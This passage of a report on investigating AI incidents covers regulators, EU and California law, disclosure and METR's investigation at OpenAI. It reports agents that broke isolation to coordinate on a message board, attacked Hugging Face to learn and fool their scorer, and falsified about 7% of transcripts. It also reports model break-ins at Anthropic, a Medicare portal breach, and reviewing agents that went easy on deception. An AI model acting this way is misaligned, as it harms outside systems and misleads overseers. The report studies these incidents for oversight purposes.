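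AI is probably closer to rail in this respect. An engineer who notices a model misbehaving has no licence for a regulator to suspend, so a regulator's promise of leniency would do little to encourage reporting. Engineers are more likely to worry about losing their job or breaking a confidentiality agreement. A confidential scheme for AI would therefore need either the companies' agreement or a law that protects reporters from their employers.

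Wei and Heim also doubt that today's independent AI databases can do what the aviation system does. The databases lack support from companies and governments, and often lack the information people need to learn from an incident. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, whereas a US directory of dam incidents combines material from several federal programmes, engineers and private collections. Methods for investigating AI incidents are still immature, so it is also unclear whether an outside database would improve investigations by developers or regulators.

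A single reporting channel would miss many incidents. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, including pilots, flight attendants, dispatchers and technicians. Most reports of collisions between aircraft and wildlife come through one system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add detail to another 7% that others had already submitted. An AI scheme could similarly have one form for developers' staff, who can name a model version, and another for users, who can describe what happened to them.

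### Would an independent agency help?

CSET wants the United States to create an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, find their root causes and recommend safety measures. The agency would be part of a system that combines mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports and reports from the public. CSET points to transport, where investigation boards' findings have informed safety measures.

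Such an agency could investigate without being invited. Anthropic changed its diagnosis of its models' break-ins because it chose to keep investigating after its first report. A company with a less embarrassing first explanation might have stopped there to avoid losing it. If the agency could demand evidence from several companies, it could also settle disputes between a developer and a deployer. In the earlier example, the bank and the developer each had only part of what they needed to test every combination of model and prompt.

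One objection is that an agency could study only a handful of incidents in depth, while AI companies were reviewing tens of thousands of cases in 2026. CSET's proposal allows for this by covering only significant incidents, but someone would have to decide which ones qualify. A fault that causes small losses in thousands of products might never look significant to anyone who sees one report at a time.

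Access to evidence is a harder problem. Investigators can take the wreckage of a plane to a hangar, but the evidence from an AI incident is usually on a company's servers, and reading it may require the company's software and a lot of computing power. A legal right to the records would be of little use if the agency did not know which records existed, so it would also need its own engineers and probably a secure way to run the model.

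Critics could also argue that nobody yet knows how to do the job. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and notes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra worries that talk of outside groups "verifying" and "auditing" companies' safety is premature.

This objection is stronger against auditing than against investigating incidents, because an auditor needs a standard to compare the company with, while an investigator can start by establishing which model did what, and when. But the investigator will face Cotra's problem with later questions, such as whether the model knew that its target was real.

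Finally, an AI agency could duplicate the work of existing regulators. If a hospital's AI system injures a patient, the health regulator will already be involved. To avoid this, the health regulator could examine the product and the hospital, while the AI agency examines the underlying model and checks whether other products have the same fault. Nobody currently has that narrower job, and starting with it seems better than making one agency responsible for everything involving AI.

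### METR's investigation at OpenAI

Without such an agency, outsiders can investigate only if a company lets them in. OpenAI let investigators in after its models broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, describes the findings and the terms of the investigation. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

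They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could describe the scope and terms in general. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

The original plan was a single two-day visit, which would not have been enough. At first, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample can't show how many agents stayed out of the attack. On the third visit, the investigators received 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used a shared message board, whether or not those agents had attacked anyone. Some of these transcripts were also in the first set. The investigators also learned on that visit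 that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent.

#### What the investigators found

OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on the message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of those ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

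Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. The agents therefore looked for a general method of fooling the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Early accounts had suggested that they did it to steal answers. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved each task, but OpenAI had not implemented that check.

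The agents organised much of this work themselves. One sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of completing a task but might give the others useful information. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks.

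#### Falsified transcripts

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified entries. The agents had found a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST".

At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Whenever they gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer rather than people. This is only slightly reassuring, because a falsified transcript misleads a human investigator just as well.

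The true share of falsified transcripts is probably above 7%, since the automated search missed some tampering that the investigators found another way. They saw no sign of more ambitious forgery, but acknowledge that a good enough forgery might leave no trace. They argue that if agents had managed an undetectable forgery, there would probably also have been some half-successful attempts, and they found none.

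Investigators should therefore compare transcripts with records that the agent could not change. METR did something similar to check whether its data was complete, picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the action that had sent each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, although many transcripts had small gaps. This kind of check finds missing transcripts, but it won't reveal a false entry about something that never appeared on the board.

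#### What the investigators could not do

OpenAI had shut down the internal model after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant METR could not re-run the main model with different evidence or instructions. METR's account of why the agents acted as they did rests largely on the agents' written reasoning. Anthropic had relied on the same kind of evidence in July, and replays later led it to change its mind.

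The transcripts were also too long for people to read in full, and many contained millions of tokens. METR gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that about 5% of the attackers used. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. When one attacker submitted malicious code under an innocent description, the agent reviewing the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second reviewer suggested that the first had, if anything, been too harsh.

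METR did not notice its analysis agents lying deliberately, but could not rule it out. Using a different developer's model for part of the work would have been a useful check, but would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to that developer's servers.

The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions about events between June 26 and July 13. It excluded the unauthorised message boards that models had used in training since May, and the agents' later break-in to more of OpenAI's systems. The investigators were also not asked to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat.

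METR also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and it acknowledges that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions. The NTSB faces much less of this pressure because an airline can't refuse to let it investigate a crash.

OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. According to the report, OpenAI had also hired CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to validate key findings. METR did not see the report in advance or check its claims. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some things remained undisclosed even with both reports available.

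### What an outside investigator should ask

In July 2026, before its first visit to OpenAI, METR had published a set of questions for examining an AI system's tendencies after a misalignment incident. Six of the questions in the OpenAI investigation closely match ones from that list:

- Which models were involved, and how was the company using them?
- What instructions did they have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
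- How did they explain their actions, and did their reasoning change?
- Did they try to hide what they were doing?
- Did they work together?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The questions that METR was allowed to answer mostly reconstruct the event. They leave out the three topics from METR's original list that matter most for preventing another incident: whether this one was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and could be corrected.

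METR's agreement with Anthropic may allow a broader investigation. Anthropic announced in September that METR would investigate all four break-ins by its models, initially for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which it would need to look for a wider pattern, and Anthropic's employees are allowed to share confidential information with it. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the four incidents as of early December 2026.

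METR has since published two other reports on Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI speeds up the company's research. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers about the redactions.

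Better access for an investigator does not always mean that the public learns more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that a company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. It supports having outsiders with access similar to an employee's examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions instead. Cotra argues for making the evidence itself public, because a field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgments that others can't examine.

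Both arguments have some merit, but they apply to different kinds of information. Details of how a developer trains its models could help competitors a great deal, but the order of events in a break-in, or the number of re-runs in which a model repeated it, usually would not. A company should have to give a more specific reason than commercial sensitivity for withholding facts like these. If it does withhold something, a second group of investigators could review the same material in confidence, so that the public would not have to rely on one team's judgment.

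### Legal duties to investigate

Most of these arrangements are voluntary, but European law requires some investigations. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to investigate a serious incident without delay after reporting it. The provider must assess the risk, take corrective action and cooperate with the authorities.

The company must also tell the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This matters more for AI than for most products, since a small change to a prompt can make a failure impossible to reproduce. The company can still act quickly. For example, it could save a complete copy of the faulty version, notify the authorities and then restore an older version.

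Article 26 also requires deployers that identify a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the provider built its high-risk system on another company's model, the report still has to reach that company.

After receiving a report, a national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, such as ordering a company to withdraw or recall a product. The authority must also inform the European Commission. These rules will have little effect until the postponed requirements for high-risk systems apply.

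The reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models already applies, and the final version of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet it. The code keeps the draft's root cause analysis and specifies that the contributing factors include the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. A report should also describe related patterns from the developer's monitoring, such as data on near misses, which few other parts of the European system cover.

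While an incident remains unresolved, the developer should send updates at least every four weeks. It should send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident and keep the records for at least five years.

Like the draft, the code does not require developers to examine the management decisions behind an incident. It is also voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it has to show in some other way that it complies with the law.

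The AI Office has powers beyond those in the code. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to appoint experts is the closest existing equivalent to a compulsory independent investigation. But American aviation tries to keep investigation separate from punishment, whereas the AI Office does both. A developer may therefore tell the experts only what it has to, because the office that appoints them can also fine it.

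California's SB 53 requires much less. A developer's report must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies and describe it in a short, plain statement, but it need not analyse the cause. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, though the state will publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. Because the law covers so few companies, the summary will have to be vague to keep readers from guessing which company it describes.

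### Telling the people affected

The Australian government learned in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). For about three months, the people responsible for the portal could not check what the agent had seen or close the route it had used. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor, but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

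OpenAI's disclosure targets of six or 12 business days, announced that September, would shorten only part of a delay like this, because a company can't publish a case before someone has found it. Anthropic's fourth incident went unnoticed from January to August. A publication target also does not guarantee that the victim is told before the public, and a victim should not have to wait for the company to finish writing a public account.

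Separate targets for each stage would be better. The company could measure the time from the event to its discovery, from discovery to telling the victim, and from then to publication. If the first takes five months and the other two take a week, the company needs better monitoring rather than faster legal review. It could send the victim a very short first notice before it knows why the model did it. The notice would only need to include which system the agent entered, when, what it seems to have accessed and whom to contact.

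The AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported the facts and the diagnosis of an incident separately. It identified the incident in its own tests in July and published a report in August on what had happened and its immediate response. A second report in October examined why Mythos 5 had behaved that way. Anthropic published its own analysis the same day, so readers could compare the two analyses.

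### From one company to the rest

Other companies may need the findings even if the incident did not affect them. Suppose a bank reports that its AI help desk invented a customer's balance. The developer discovers that its model sometimes makes up a record when a database returns an empty result. (This example is invented.) Each audience needs a different version of the finding:

| Audience | What it needs | What the developer can leave out |
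|---|---|---|
| Deployers | Affected model versions, the trigger, a temporary fix and a way to search their own logs | The bank's name and details of the model's training |
| Rival developers | The type of failure and a test for it | The developer's customers, prices and release plans |
| The public | What happened, how many people it affected, what changed and what remains uncertain | Personal data and anything that makes an attack easy |
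| Regulators | All of this, plus the evidence behind it | Personal data that is not relevant |

The notice to deployers is the most urgent, because they can act on it the same day, for example by making the scaffolding stop whenever the database returns nothing. The notice should go to every deployer that uses an affected version, including those that have not complained, since the developer usually can't tell which products query a database. Companies that reach the model through a cloud provider may not be on the developer's customer list, so the cloud provider would have to forward the notice.

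Rivals can also benefit from a company's findings. After OpenAI publicly disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic searched old transcripts and discovered break-ins by its own models. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have also had an agreement since 2025 to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. They can share more detail privately than in public, but small companies and academic laboratories outside the group won't receive it.

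#### Liability

A company's lawyers may advise against sending any of these notices. A written statement that the model invents balances could become evidence in a lawsuit, and it proves that the company knew of the problem by the date it was sent. Some companies therefore have lawyers direct their investigations, which can keep the analysis confidential. Not sending a notice is also a legal risk, because customers who later lose money can argue that the company knew about the danger and did not warn them.

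American hospitals have a partial solution. Under a 2005 law, courts generally can't use the safety analyses that hospitals prepare for specialised patient safety organisations, but patients can still obtain their medical records. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's analysis of an incident's causes while leaving the logs available to people who were harmed. Without access to the logs, victims could rarely reconstruct what a model did, so the rule would mainly protect companies.

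#### Antitrust

Competition law makes some companies nervous about talking to rivals. In 2014, the US antitrust authorities said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause problems, because such information is usually technical, unlike the prices or plans that competitors might use to collude. The same reasoning should apply to sharing a description of how a model fails and a test for that failure.

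Agreeing on how to respond to a failure is riskier than sharing information about it. If three developers tell each other that their agents attack outside systems, they are exchanging safety information, but if they then agree to delay their next models, they are limiting competition, even if the delay is a good idea. Companies that want to make such an agreement would be safer with a government's explicit permission. They can avoid most of the risk of sharing ordinary findings by publishing them or sending them through a neutral body that removes commercial details.

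#### Publishing without helping attackers

Security researchers usually report a software flaw to the company privately, allow time for a fix, often 90 days, and then publish. The EchoLeak flaw, for example, was fixed before its technical details became public. This process works less well for a fault in a model. Retraining may take longer than 90 days and may make the fault rarer without removing it, and people who run an open-weight model may never install the corrected version. The same malicious text may also work on other developers' models, so publishing after one company's fix could still put the others at risk.

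A company can usually publish the type of fault, the conditions that trigger it and the temporary fix without including text that an attacker could copy. It also has to consider third parties. METR left out some of the search terms used to select its transcripts because they named outside services that nobody had yet publicly connected to the incident. Publishing the names could have directed attackers to those services before their owners had fixed anything.

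Other researchers can't check a fix if the developer withholds the inputs that caused the failure. Trusted researchers and affected deployers could receive those inputs privately. Developers also need to limit who sees recurrence tests, because if they publish every version of a test, the text may end up in the training data of later models and make the test less useful. A developer could publish a few examples to show what the test measures and share the rest only with people who agree to keep them out of training.
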